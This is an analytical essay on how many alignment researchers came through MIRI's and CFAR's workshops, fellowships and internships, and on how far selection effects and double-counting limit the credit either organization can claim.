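# How many AI safety researchers came through MIRI's programs, and how much credit MIRI can claim

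## The programs MIRI ran and how they recruited researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their users want, even when the systems are much more capable than the users. Between 2015 and early 2020, MIRI ran workshops, summer fellowships and internships for mathematicians and programmers who might take up the problem. Some attendees went on to work in the field, and MIRI has cited them when fundraising.

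MIRI ran most of these programs with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR's origins to 2011, when Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work on people's difficulty thinking clearly about AI risk. CFAR's ordinary workshops were not about AI and had 909 alumni by July 2017, so "CFAR alumni" is a much wider group than the alumni of the programs described here.

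MIRI looked for mathematicians first and later added a large effort to find programmers, as its research changed. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI wrote that from 2013 it focused on agent foundations (roughly, the mathematics of how an ideal artificial agent would reason and decide) and on giving the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort was a more engineering-heavy line of research.

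### Research workshops and the Summer Fellows Program

MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) estimated that fewer than five people worked on alignment full-time in mid-2014. Interest rose after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and MIRI, with a research team of three, set up six summer workshops and a longer fellowship. It wanted to ease its "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do "MIRI-style" research, which is a narrower goal than enlarging the field, although MIRI hoped to do both.

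At the research workshops, invited mathematicians and computer scientists worked together on open problems for a few days. At the first one in 2015, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture in decision theory. Sam Eisenstat later disproved both the conjecture and a revised version of it. MIRI hired Garrabrant that December and Eisenstat in 2017. MIRI also sponsored 36 "MIRIx" events in 2015, which local groups organized, and held three more research workshops in 2017.

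MIRI's accounts credit different activities for Garrabrant's hiring. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributed his hiring, and that of Mihály Bárász, to a successful fundraiser and the summer workshop series. Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in Review*, credited the workshops and the summer fellowship together. Garrabrant had also been a paid research associate, working for MIRI from another institution, before he joined full-time. This record doesn't show which activity led to his hiring, even though MIRI knew him well.

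The fellowship was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a residential course of two to three weeks. It ran every summer from 2015 to 2019, under the name AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2017 and 2018. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the 2016 timetable most fully. Fellows spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course in MIRI's research agenda and three on joint research. The last three days covered forecasting practice, one-on-one meetings with MIRI researchers and plans for later collaboration. The 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders.

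Later programs also combined teaching with research. CFAR advertised its 2018 *AI Summer Fellows Program* as offering crash courses in decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet proved), along with technical research alongside MIRI staff. MIRI (2018) judged that year's program more mathematical than the previous one and better at starting lasting collaborations. CFAR (2019) reported that 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers attended the 2019 program, where they tried doing research, heard from the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, and practiced writing up their ideas as blog posts.

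| Year | Name | Dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MSFP | 7–26 July | 14 or more (the organizers' minimum for going ahead) |
| 2016 | MSFP | 16 days in June | 14 attendees |
| 2017 | AISFP | September | 20 places, 50 applications |
| 2018 | AISFP | 27 June–14 July | 30 places, over 170 applications |
| 2019 | MSFP | 9–24 August | 31 participants |

The five editions had a little over 100 places in total. MIRI sponsored the first one. Invited participants attended free, which in 2019 included food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California.

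### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

By 2018 MIRI needed programmers. Much of its new work was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like abstract mathematics, and an annual retreat for mathematicians was a poor way to find people who could build software. In February 2018 MIRI and CFAR held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop. CFAR had tried something similar once before, in September 2016, when it used a grant from the Future of Life Institute to add a day of alignment discussion to one of its standard workshops for machine learning people. MIRI did not co-run that event and it was not part of the AIRCS series, though at least one attendee later mistook it for an AIRCS workshop. People can easily make this sort of mistake when a survey asks which workshop they attended.

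AIRCS workshops lasted four to five days and took about 15 people each. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mix of rationality training, loosely similar to CFAR's, and sessions on AI risk covering forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths. Staff came mostly from MIRI and CFAR. Many participants came from communities whose style of thinking the organizers liked, such as functional programming. MIRI paid for everything, including travel from anywhere in the world.

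According to an announcement by CFAR (2019), MSFP ran once a year and leaned toward mathematics, especially problems from MIRI's "Embedded Agency" agenda, which concerns how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. AIRCS ran about every two months, leaned toward computer science, and was also open to people with no earlier interest in AI safety.

AIRCS was the larger program by headcount. MIRI and CFAR ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. At 15 people each, that is roughly 240 places. The number of distinct people was probably lower, since one of the 2019 workshops was a follow-up for alumni.

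### Internships and retraining grants

MIRI had three research interns in 2015. The internship program grew in 2018, when six interns came for ten weeks over the summer and more arrived later in the year. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports nine interns for the year, who stayed about two and a half months on average and cost around $170,000 in total, or close to $19,000 each. MIRI said it had raised wages to compete for engineers with other offers. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two.

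The internships overlapped heavily with other programs. All six summer interns also attended that year's AISFP, and in August they joined a weekend workshop with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI (2018) listed Evan Hubinger among the workshop's MIRI participants. Someone counting alumni program by program could therefore list him as a MIRI intern, a CHAI workshop participant and (very probably) an AISFP fellow. Hubinger worked with Garrabrant and others on "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper MIRI rated among its most important of 2019, and he interned at OpenAI before MIRI hired him.

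The retraining grants were the smallest of the programs. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, recommended a $150,000 grant to MIRI to support programmers and other technical people for three to six months each while they left their jobs and prepared for careers in the field. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also handled recruiting, picked the recipients without a formal application process. He had met the first three through his recruiting work.

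MIRI made two grants in 2018, totaling $54,000. Both recipients reproduced published results in deep reinforcement learning, a common exercise for people entering machine learning. One then found work in AI safety, and the other took a data science job. MIRI named one recipient, Carroll Wainwright, who became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. One person entering AI safety is a good result for $54,000 if the grant caused it, but Shlegeris was mainly looking for people who had already more or less decided to work in the field, so that recipient might have entered it anyway.

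### From workshop to job offer

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. Two years later it had eight more, with a ninth due to start in February 2020 who would bring the research team to 20. In the fundraising appeal that announced these figures, MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials were "typically drawn" from AIRCS.

Recruits usually applied, had a conversation, and attended a workshop, then did an internship or a paid trial before receiving an offer (one new staff member was on a six-month trial at the time). Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, joined MIRI through one of these workshops in 2018. MIRI told its donors in spring 2019 that, of the people who attended in 2018, one had joined full-time and four had become interns. MIRI thought that around ten more had good prospects of joining within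 a year, and several others had gone to other safety organizations. Eight workshops of 15 people would make about 120 places, so one early hire is under one percent, though later hires would raise that share.

"Typically" comes without a number, and the word appeared in a request for donations. The claim is still plausible, because MIRI openly used AIRCS to assess candidates as well as to teach them, and described the workshops as very useful for getting to know people it might hire. This makes the hires harder to interpret, since a workshop that serves partly as a long interview will be followed by job offers even if it changes nobody's career plans. Before AIRCS, MIRI also hired some people it already knew. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom it hired in 2017, had both been its research associates two years earlier.

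MIRI's aims went beyond hiring for itself, and it said the programs had also led to hires at other organizations. CFAR's figures from August 2019 cover jobs across the field, so they belong with the attempts at a full count.

### How CFAR's part changed

In 2015 and 2016 CFAR acted more or less as a contractor, running the summer program at MIRI's request to strengthen MIRI's pool of researchers. Most of CFAR's other work in those years had little to do with recruiting for MIRI, although its staff did look out for promising people at ordinary workshops. In December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety, and the arrangement began to change.

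The 2017 summer program shows the change. CFAR (2017) wrote in its retrospective that this time MIRI "didn't need us" to run it. CFAR went ahead anyway and spent most of September on it, because it wanted to get better at helping people work on AI risk and because time with mathematicians and programmers tended to give it new ideas. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) listed the program among MIRI's own activities, as something it ran with CFAR. Both descriptions can be true, but a reader who has only MIRI's list would assume that the program depended on MIRI, while CFAR's account suggests that much of the initiative in 2017 came from outside MIRI.

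Some CFAR staff started AIRCS as a fairly independent project that occasionally used CFAR's logistical help. MIRI covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run the workshops. As the series grew, CFAR put more of its own effort into it, until AIRCS was one of its two or three most important activities. By 2019 the two organizations described AIRCS and MSFP as joint programs. MIRI supplied much of the money and most of the technical content, and it had the jobs to offer, while CFAR supplied the venue, the teaching methods and a large part of the staff.

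### The end of the programs, and the 2026 fellowship

MIRI had planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020 and was considering a shorter MSFP. The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and the last MSFP was in 2019. CFAR announced a sabbatical in June 2020.

COVID-19 stopped the events, but the main reason they never came back was a change in MIRI's research plans. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI reported that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the research directions it had been hiring for and was scaling them back. With no engineering team to fill, MIRI had much less reason to pay for AIRCS. On its page for the workshops, MIRI says that it was not actively planning any as of 2023.

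MIRI ran a fellowship again in summer 2026, this time in AI governance. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications to an eight-week program under MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could monitor and enforce limits on AI development. Fellows would receive $1,200 a week and work remotely after a first week in Berkeley. The suggested projects included ways to detect AI training on monitored chips and an analysis of the US president's legal powers to halt AI development. As with MIRI's earlier programs, one of the main goals was to find full-time hires. MIRI wrote in *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* that it does not plan another fellowship in the near future. The fellows are governance researchers, so anyone counting the alignment researchers who came through MIRI should either leave them out or state that the definition has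 been widened.

### Three separate questions

People who ask what these programs achieved tend to run three questions together.

- **How many alumni work in the field?** This is a matter of counting, once someone has settled who is an alumnus and which jobs qualify.
- **How many work in it because of the program?** To answer this, one has to estimate what the same people would have done if they had never attended.
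- **How much of the credit for those people is MIRI's?** This depends on how one treats CFAR, the funders and the other programs that the same people attended.

The number of a program's alumni who work in alignment can be much larger than the number who do so because of the program. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 alumni of a program run jointly by MIRI and CFAR work in alignment, and that 10 of them would be doing something else if the program had not existed. A fundraising letter could truthfully mention 30 researchers, but the program added at most 10 people to the field. If the program needed both organizations, each could truthfully say that those 10 would not be working in alignment without it, and a donor who added the two claims would count the same 10 people twice.

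## Counting the alumni who became alignment researchers

A forward count starts from the people who attended a program and looks for the ones who became alignment researchers. A backward count starts from people already working in alignment and looks for the ones who had attended the program. Both methods can turn up exactly the same people, but they divide by different totals:

- forward share = alumni who became researchers ÷ all alumni
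- backward share = alumni who became researchers ÷ all researchers

If a program has many more alumni than the field has researchers, the share of researchers who are alumni will be much larger than the share of alumni who become researchers. In its December 2019 progress report, CFAR (2019) wrote that 38 of the 66 technical alignment researchers at five organizations (58%) had attended a workshop. But CFAR's ordinary workshops already had 909 alumni in July 2017, so those 38 people were at most about 4% of everyone who had attended. The 58% therefore doesn't show that attending made a research career likely.

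The forward share is more useful for deciding whether to run another workshop of the same kind. The backward share measures how much of the field had some contact with the workshops. CFAR published a forward count for AIRCS and a backward count for all workshops together, so the two counts also cover different groups of alumni.

### Early claims about the 2015 summer program

The first claims were informal and concerned the 2015 MSFP. In its review of that year, CFAR quoted Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who called the program "a resounding success" that had led directly to multiple MIRI hires, but he gave no number. The quotation was a client's endorsement in a CFAR fundraising post, since MIRI had paid CFAR $85,000 for the program on top of covering its costs. Open Philanthropy likewise judged, in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, its explanation of a grant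 to CFAR, that the program had apparently succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI.

When readers asked Soares what he had meant by success, he explained in a comment under CFAR's review that he had expected the program to nudge a few people slightly toward alignment research. Drawing in at least one very talented person who would not otherwise have become an alignment researcher was enough for him to call it a resounding success. He would have been astonished if half the attendees had become researchers. One participant was more doubtful and thought new ideas and social connections could explain the hires, even if nobody had gained new skills.

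Another commenter, a mathematician, counted two new researchers for MIRI, not including themselves. The mathematician thought several other fellows would have accepted jobs if MIRI had had the money and staff to take them on. If that's right, the number of hires partly reflects MIRI's budget in 2015 and understates how many fellows were willing to work in the field.

In 2016 MIRI gave more exact numbers, counting one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 program. This fits "multiple hires", and it fits a count of two if the commenter didn't count one of the part-time researchers. If 14 people took part, which was the organizers' minimum, the full-time researcher would be 7% of the group and all three would be 21%. Both percentages would be lower if more people came.

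The full-time researcher was very probably Scott Garrabrant. MIRI described him in *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) as one of the program's most impressive attendees. He belongs in any forward count of MSFP, although CFAR noted in a later case study that he had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems as a graduate student.

Mihály Bárász, whose hiring MIRI announced alongside Garrabrant's, is harder to classify. He had attended MIRI's earliest workshops and worked with it several times since, and he was the lead author of a paper on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. MIRI didn't describe him as a summer fellow. A count that follows the 2015 fellows forward would therefore leave him out, but a count that starts with MIRI researchers and looks back for any who had ever attended a MIRI workshop would include him.

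In 2015, CFAR tried to measure its effects more systematically. It devised a provisional measure of participants' strategic usefulness before and after a program, meaning roughly how well placed they were to help with important problems. CFAR started tracking this measure but found it too unwieldy and too socially awkward to use regularly. Counting career changes is cruder, but it doesn't require staff to rate the participants themselves.

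### The forward count for AIRCS

According to CFAR, 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research by December 2019. MIRI had hired six graduates and was considering more. Others had accepted positions at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford; at Ought, a nonprofit research lab; and on OpenAI's alignment team.

CFAR believed that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 outcomes. It also reported that three of the 12 people, two interns and one full-time employee, had since left their positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

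The 16 AIRCS workshops of 2018 and 2019 had roughly 240 places between them, which is enough to estimate the rates.

| AIRCS graduates, December 2019 | Number | Share of about 240 places | Average per workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a technical safety job or internship | 12 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Took one, with a causal role for AIRCS in CFAR's view | 9 | 3.8% | 0.56 |
| Took one and had not left the field | 9 | 3.8% | 0.56 |
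| Joined MIRI as hires | 6 | 2.5% | 0.38 |

In the table, AIRCS had a causal role in nine of the 12 placements, and nine of the 12 graduates placed were still in the field. These may not be the same nine people, but at least six must be in both groups. By CFAR's account, then, between six and nine people (2.5% to 3.8% of places) were still doing alignment research in December 2019 and had got there partly because of AIRCS.

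The 5% is a share of workshop places, and some people took more than one. If everyone at the 2019 follow-up workshop had been to an earlier one, there were about 225 distinct participants and the share is 5.3%. If repeat attendance was much more common and only 180 people attended in all, the share is 6.7%. Repeat attendance can't change the share much unless it was extremely common, and it doesn't affect the average of three placements for every four workshops.

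Timing could matter more. Half the workshops took place in 2019, and someone who attended that autumn had little chance to finish a degree, leave a job or get through a hiring process by December. On these figures, the placement rate for the 2018 workshops was at most 10% by then, which assumes that all 12 placements came from that year's roughly 120 places. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the 12 may have attended in 2019.

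CFAR expected more alumni to enter the field later, and wrote that similar programs had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. MIRI's figures are consistent with such a delay. In spring 2019 it reported one full-time hire from the 2018 workshops, and by December it had hired six AIRCS graduates. Part of that increase could have come from the 2019 workshops, but some probably came from 2018 participants who were still partway through the process in spring.

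Counting internships has the opposite effect, because an internship of two or three months is a weak sign that someone will have a research career. Two of the three people who had left were interns. Without them, there were at most ten placements, or about 4% of places. CFAR didn't publish how many of the remaining placements were internships, so the number of people who had taken ordinary jobs could be lower still.

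It is hard to judge whether a rate of around 5% is low. The workshops were short and admitted people who were new to AI safety. Soares had set his bar for the much longer summer program at one additional researcher, meaning someone who would not have entered the field otherwise. CFAR estimated that AIRCS had some causal role in about one placement for every two workshops, but "some causal role" is a looser standard than Soares's.

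The six MIRI hires also partly support MIRI's statement that it "typically" found its hires through AIRCS. MIRI's research team grew by eight in 2018 and 2019. If all six graduates joined as researchers and stayed, they made up three-quarters of that growth.

The forward count covers only AIRCS. CFAR gave no separate figure for fellows of the 2016–2019 summer programs, which had about 95 places in total. Adding MIRI's three researchers from 2015 to the 12 AIRCS placements gives about 15 people who took a research position, paid internship or part-time role after AIRCS or the 2015 summer program. This is the best available estimate of how many alumni had entered the field by the end of 2019, but it is probably too low because it leaves out the other four summer programs. It includes the three people who had left their positions.

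### The backward count across five organizations

CFAR's backward count appeared later in the same post, in its request for donations. It covered 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, FHI, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. CFAR reported that 38 of them had attended "a workshop of some sort" and that workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of their careers. Those 15 are 23% of the 66 researchers and 39% of the 38 who had attended.

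The phrase "a workshop of some sort" is broad, because CFAR used "workshop" in the same post for its standard rationality courses, mentorship and instructor training, AIRCS, and MSFP. A researcher who had once spent a few days learning to make better plans would qualify, even if the event included no teaching about alignment. CFAR didn't break the 38 down by type of workshop, so we can't count them all as alumni of MIRI's programs.

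In the forward count, only nine people who had moved from AIRCS into technical safety work were still doing it in December 2019, so at most nine of the 38 can have reached their jobs that way. The other 29 or more had attended something else, such as MSFP or an ordinary CFAR workshop, or were already in the field when they went to AIRCS.

CFAR saw a causal role for AIRCS in nine placements, so at least six of the 15 careers in the backward count must have involved a different workshop. Adding the nine and the 15 to get 24 careers would very likely count some people twice.

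CFAR saw a causal role in 75% of the AIRCS placements, but for only about 39% of the researchers who had attended any workshop. There are fairly ordinary explanations for the gap. AIRCS was about alignment, and most of CFAR's other workshops weren't. Everyone counted in the AIRCS placements had also attended before taking the position, whereas the count of researchers includes anyone who had ever attended a workshop. And CFAR wrote "at least 15", which suggests it left out some cases it was unsure about.

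### When the researchers attended

The 38 researchers may not all have attended before they started working in alignment. The forward count deals with this, because CFAR counted only people who took positions "subsequently". It made no such restriction in the backward count, at least not explicitly. Several people had reasons to attend a workshop after they had already entered the field:

- MIRI lent its researchers to help run AIRCS workshops.
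- In 2018 or 2019 CFAR held a workshop at FHI itself, with members of FHI's new Research Scholars Program.
- Some researchers taught at workshops. Andrew Critch, whom MIRI hired as a research fellow in September 2015, was one of CFAR's founders.

It is unclear whether CFAR counted instructors as having "attended". If it did, part of the 58% reflects alignment researchers staffing the workshops. Even if it didn't, the FHI workshop shows how someone could enter the count after getting the job. The figure of 15 careers should be less affected, since a workshop can't have helped someone into a position they already held, though it could have persuaded them to stay.

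### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The choice of organizations also matters. CFAR acknowledged that "technical alignment researcher" is a fuzzy category that includes people outside the five organizations. The post's author picked those five because they seemed a natural and clearly bounded group. This is a reasonable way to get a checkable list of names, but it leaves out some of CFAR's own successes. The 66 don't include the graduates who went to Ought, although the forward count does, or Carroll Wainwright, the retraining-grant recipient who joined the Partnership on AI.

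The five organizations also include MIRI, which used the workshops to recruit. Including MIRI raises the overall share somewhat above that of the other four, but attendance was clearly common among their researchers too. MIRI had about 19 researchers at the end of 2019. If CFAR counted all 19 and every one of them had attended a workshop, then 19 of the other 47 researchers, or 40%, had also attended. The share outside MIRI was at least this high, and it would be higher if some MIRI researchers had never attended.

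The effect of adding other organizations is harder to judge. If another 34 people, a number invented for illustration, were doing technical alignment research in 2019 in universities, at smaller nonprofits or on their own, the total would be 100. The backward share would then be 38% if none of them had attended a workshop and 55% if half had. The 58% could therefore be quite a bit too high for the field as a whole, depending on how many of the people CFAR didn't check had attended one.

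### How CFAR arrived at its judgments

Staff can look up how many people attended a workshop and how many work at MIRI, but they have to judge whether a workshop played a causal role. CFAR introduced the AIRCS figure with "from what we can tell" and promised more details in "2019 Impact Data". It is unclear whether CFAR published that document. The progress report does not list names, describe how staff reached each judgment, or give a threshold for a non-trivial role. Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether a remark that made someone apply for a job slightly sooner would count.

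CFAR wrote that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops. Some were obvious because participants told staff they had changed careers, but it only strongly suspected others. For 2020, it hoped to hire someone to help Dan Keys gather and analyze data, and it planned to set up an outside advisory board that would publish reports on CFAR's progress.

A forward count that relies on participants' reports is probably too low, because some alumni lose touch. Someone who attended AIRCS, finished a doctorate and joined a university group two years later might never have told CFAR. This is less of a problem for the backward count, because staff could compare the names of 66 researchers with their attendance records. However, that count misses any researcher whom nobody thought to put on the list.

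MATS, a more recent research fellowship in AI safety, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It asked where they worked and what they thought the program had done for them. The results therefore include former fellows' own views on causation, which CFAR's published figures don't appear to include. But the survey was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were heavily overrepresented, so a forward share calculated only from respondents would be too high. The analysis also treats alumni's views of MATS's influence as subjective reports, which seems right because people can be sincerely mistaken about what caused their careers.

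CFAR's numbers don't depend on who chose to reply, because the denominator was everyone who attended (or, in the backward count, everyone at the five organizations). But CFAR staff decided what counted as a causal role, and they were raising money at the time. I would treat the 12 placements and the 38 attendees as fairly reliable, since people in such a small field could easily have noticed an exaggeration. I would treat the nine and the 15 as informed opinions.

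Both counts also cover only careers. CFAR thought that its workshops also helped people reason about existential risk, gave them some technical education and led to useful friendships. The CFAR author guessed that such effects made up about half of the organization's total impact, but conceded that the evidence for them was harder to inspect. If that guess is right, the counts understate the programs' value, but that is no reason to raise the number of researchers.

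### What has happened to the figures since 2019

The December 2019 figures are now almost seven years old, and the two kinds of count have aged differently.

A forward count of AIRCS alumni would be easier to interpret today. The last workshops took place in early 2020, so the group is complete, and even the final participants have had more than six years to find research jobs. The number of placements could have grown well beyond 12 through the delayed effects that CFAR expected. Some of the early recruits will also have left, especially after MIRI scaled back the research it had hired many of them to do. A new count would need to separate people who ever worked in the field from people who still do, as CFAR did with the three who had left.

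The share of alignment researchers who came through these programs has almost certainly fallen, because the field has grown and the programs have stopped adding alumni. A single MATS cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the tenth cohort ran in summer 2026. CFAR's 2019 list had 66 researchers, about two-thirds the number of mentors in one MATS cohort. The MATS figures can't replace a headcount of the field, because the fellows are still in training and some mentors may not be technical alignment researchers. They do show that 66 is a poor denominator for any claim about the present.

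If the field grew to 660 researchers, ten times the size of CFAR's list, and all 38 workshop attendees stayed but no other alumni joined, the backward share would fall from 58% to under 6%. For the share to stay at 58%, about 380 of the 660 would need to have attended. That is more than the roughly 350 places in all the AIRCS workshops of 2018 and 2019 and all five summer programs combined, so even if every place had produced a researcher, some of the 380 would have to come from CFAR's ordinary workshops.

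## How participants were selected, and what that does to the count

Staff chose people for MSFP and AIRCS who they thought might be good at alignment research. Some were already heading into the field, and a few had already applied for a job at MIRI. So alumni would have become alignment researchers more often than other mathematicians and programmers even if the workshops had taught them nothing.

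### Getting into the Summer Fellows Program

In 2015, anyone interested in the summer program could fill in a two-minute form to book an admissions interview. The organizers also asked readers to forward the announcement to anyone they thought should come. If staff filled every place, the admission rate fell from 40% in 2017 to under 18% in 2018.

MIRI (2019) aimed the last edition at mathematicians and programmers with "a serious interest" in making technical progress on alignment. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* asked applicants to describe their technical background, their research interests and a time they had been wrong. It also asked them to explain embedded agency as if to a bright middle schooler and to solve two probability puzzles. In one puzzle, one bag holds two red marbles and another holds one red and three blue. If you pick a bag at random and draw a red marble,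 the chance that the next marble from that bag is also red is four in five. Most questions were optional, but people who answered them well probably already enjoyed the kind of reasoning MIRI did and knew something about its research.

Staff interviewed the finalists in the first half of April. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, they then sent each applicant an acceptance, a rejection or a waitlist notice.

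Applying could help people who didn't get in. MIRI asked applicants if it could share their names with Open Philanthropy and FHI, which sometimes had jobs to fill, and the announcement also invited its readers to apply to AIRCS. Some rejected applicants may therefore have entered the field because they applied, which makes them a less reliable comparison group.

### Getting into AIRCS

Buck Shlegeris, who picked the recipients of the retraining grants, also chose the participants for AIRCS. In November 2019 he said he split his time about equally between technical research and recruitment. He also taught at the AIRCS workshops and did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs.

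Shlegeris also looked for candidates on a five-day trip he led along the US East Coast, visiting meetups for readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex* and local groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that every software engineer in effective altruism who could imagine wanting to work at MIRI should apply. At the same time, MIRI was getting more selective. Shlegeris said that since late 2017 he had come to think it needed to be pickier about engineers' technical ability. MIRI hired about five engineers in the year after November 2018, half as many as he had predicted.

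Participants at the same workshop could still differ a lot in how much they knew about AI safety. At one AIRCS workshop in 2019, one participant was already doing a doctorate related to AI safety and another could cite individual papers in conversation, while others were newcomers who came out of curiosity. If the doctoral student later took a research job, a forward count of AIRCS alumni would include them whether or not the workshop had influenced that choice.

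Some attendees already worked with MIRI. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer who collaborated with MIRI's researchers, thought he had been to eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with other programmers. It is unclear whether CFAR counted him as a participant or as staff.

### Arthur Milchior's application to MIRI

MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to a first-hand account of AIRCS and MIRI's application process by the logician Arthur Milchior. Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher, saw Shlegeris's appeal to software engineers in February 2019 and applied. The process had five steps:

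1. An online programming quiz.
2. Two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the first about Milchior's background and motives and the second about computer science.
3. A two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid well.
4. An AIRCS workshop, about a month later.
5. A decision, half a week after the workshop.

MIRI invited Milchior to AIRCS before Milchior had done the programming task, because it wanted them to meet before it decided on an internship. At the workshop, someone from MIRI advised Milchior to treat the event as a chance to meet people, not as a job interview. Milchior found this hard because the staff asked participants to practice CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. Milchior's main problem was needing a job, and the same staff might influence whether Milchior got one. A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI didn't want to move forward for now.

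Shlegeris confirmed in a public reply that the workshop had been decisive. He had correctly expected Milchior to do well on the programming task, but had guessed that someone with so little background in AI safety wouldn't fit at MIRI immediately. He thought the invitation was worth the risk. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that AIRCS was partly, but not entirely, a recruiting program for MIRI. The staff disputed several remarks that Milchior had recalled, and Milchior accepted that some of them were probably misremembered. Nobody disputed the order of events or the workshop's role in the decision.

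Milchior had applied to MIRI before anyone suggested a workshop. If MIRI had offered the internship, Milchior would still have met the definition CFAR used for its 12 placements, which was AIRCS graduates who later took a position in technical safety research.

### When hiring runs through a workshop

Suppose MIRI sends 20 job applicants to AIRCS and hires six of them, but would have hired the same six after an ordinary interview. (These numbers are invented.) MIRI could truthfully tell its donors that all its new hires came through AIRCS, although the workshop made no difference to who was hired. The more consistently an employer uses a workshop as an interview, the closer the share of alumni among its hires gets to 100%.

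A workshop can also make a difference by teaching an employer about a participant, even if it doesn't change the participant. Shlegeris guessed beforehand that Milchior wouldn't get an offer, but a better week in Bodega Bay might have led to one. Helping an employer judge a candidate is a real benefit, and CFAR might reasonably have counted it as a causal role, but it isn't evidence that AIRCS persuaded anyone to care about alignment or taught them how to work on it.

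No published figure separates the AIRCS graduates who had already applied to MIRI from those who first considered working there at a workshop. For the six graduates MIRI had hired by December 2019, that breakdown would be more informative than the total.

### Separating the program's effect from selection

The general problem has a simple formula. Let P be the share of participants who become alignment researchers, and N the share of some group of non-participants who do. Let P₀ be the share of the participants who would have become researchers if they had never attended. Then:

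observed gap = effect of the program + gap that would have existed anyway

P − N = (P − P₀) + (P₀ − N)

The second bracket is the selection effect. The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because P₀ cancels out. But nobody can observe P₀, since the participants did attend, so researchers have to find a comparison group whose N is close to P₀, which makes the second bracket close to zero. Programmers in general are a bad choice because almost none of them become alignment researchers, so N is near zero and the selection effect is nearly as large as P₀.

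In this example, the numbers are invented and the program has no effect. There are 400 applicants. A hundred are committed to alignment, and 40% of them will become researchers whether or not they get in. The other 300 are only curious, and 4% of them will become researchers. Staff can't see directly who is committed, but they can judge it fairly well from interviews.

| | Committed | Curious | Become researchers | Share |
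|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 admitted applicants | 75 | 25 | 30 + 1 = 31 | 31% |
| 300 rejected applicants | 25 | 275 | 10 + 11 = 21 | 7% |

The program has 31 successful alumni, and its participants become researchers more than four times as often as the people it turned away. In the formula, P and P₀ are both 31% and N is 7%, so the whole gap of 24 percentage points comes from selection.

A backward count would look impressive too. If these applicants were the field's only source of researchers, 31 out of 52, or 60%, would be alumni. CFAR reported a similar share, 58%, for attendance at any of its workshops. The inputs here are made up, so the similarity isn't evidence about CFAR, but a program that changed nobody's career could still have a share that large.

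P₀ probably varied between MIRI's programs. MSFP asked for a serious interest in alignment, so many of its fellows may already have been on their way into the field. AIRCS was open to people who had never thought about AI safety, very few of whom would have become alignment researchers without some push. But it also admitted MIRI job applicants, who were much more likely to enter the field anyway. Selection could explain nearly all of the 12 placements if most were job applicants, but it explains little if most were newcomers.

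### People whom a list of successes leaves out

Selection makes a program look better than it was. Counting only successes can also hide harm, because the list leaves out anyone who might have become a researcher but lost interest at a workshop.

Milchior viewed AIRCS positively overall, but left still not knowing what concrete work one could do on alignment or why the staff thought the risk was so high. A participant in CFAR's 2016 machine learning workshop described leaving similarly confused. Both left without the understanding the organizers hoped to give them, and neither would appear in a count of placements, though neither account shows that a workshop drove a future researcher out of the field.

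Salamon listed several results that she considered good and intended: some people went straight to MIRI, some attended several workshops over months or years before moving into the field, and others realized after a workshop that AI safety wasn't for them. The last may save someone years in the wrong job, but it reduces the number of researchers if the person would otherwise have stayed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program brings in ten people who would have done something else and discourages three who would have become researchers. A list of careers the program helped would contain at least ten names, but the field would have grown by only seven people. CFAR's nine careers in which AIRCS played a causal role are a list of this kind, with no losses subtracted. Comparing P with P₀ does account for losses, because the three discouraged people lower P.

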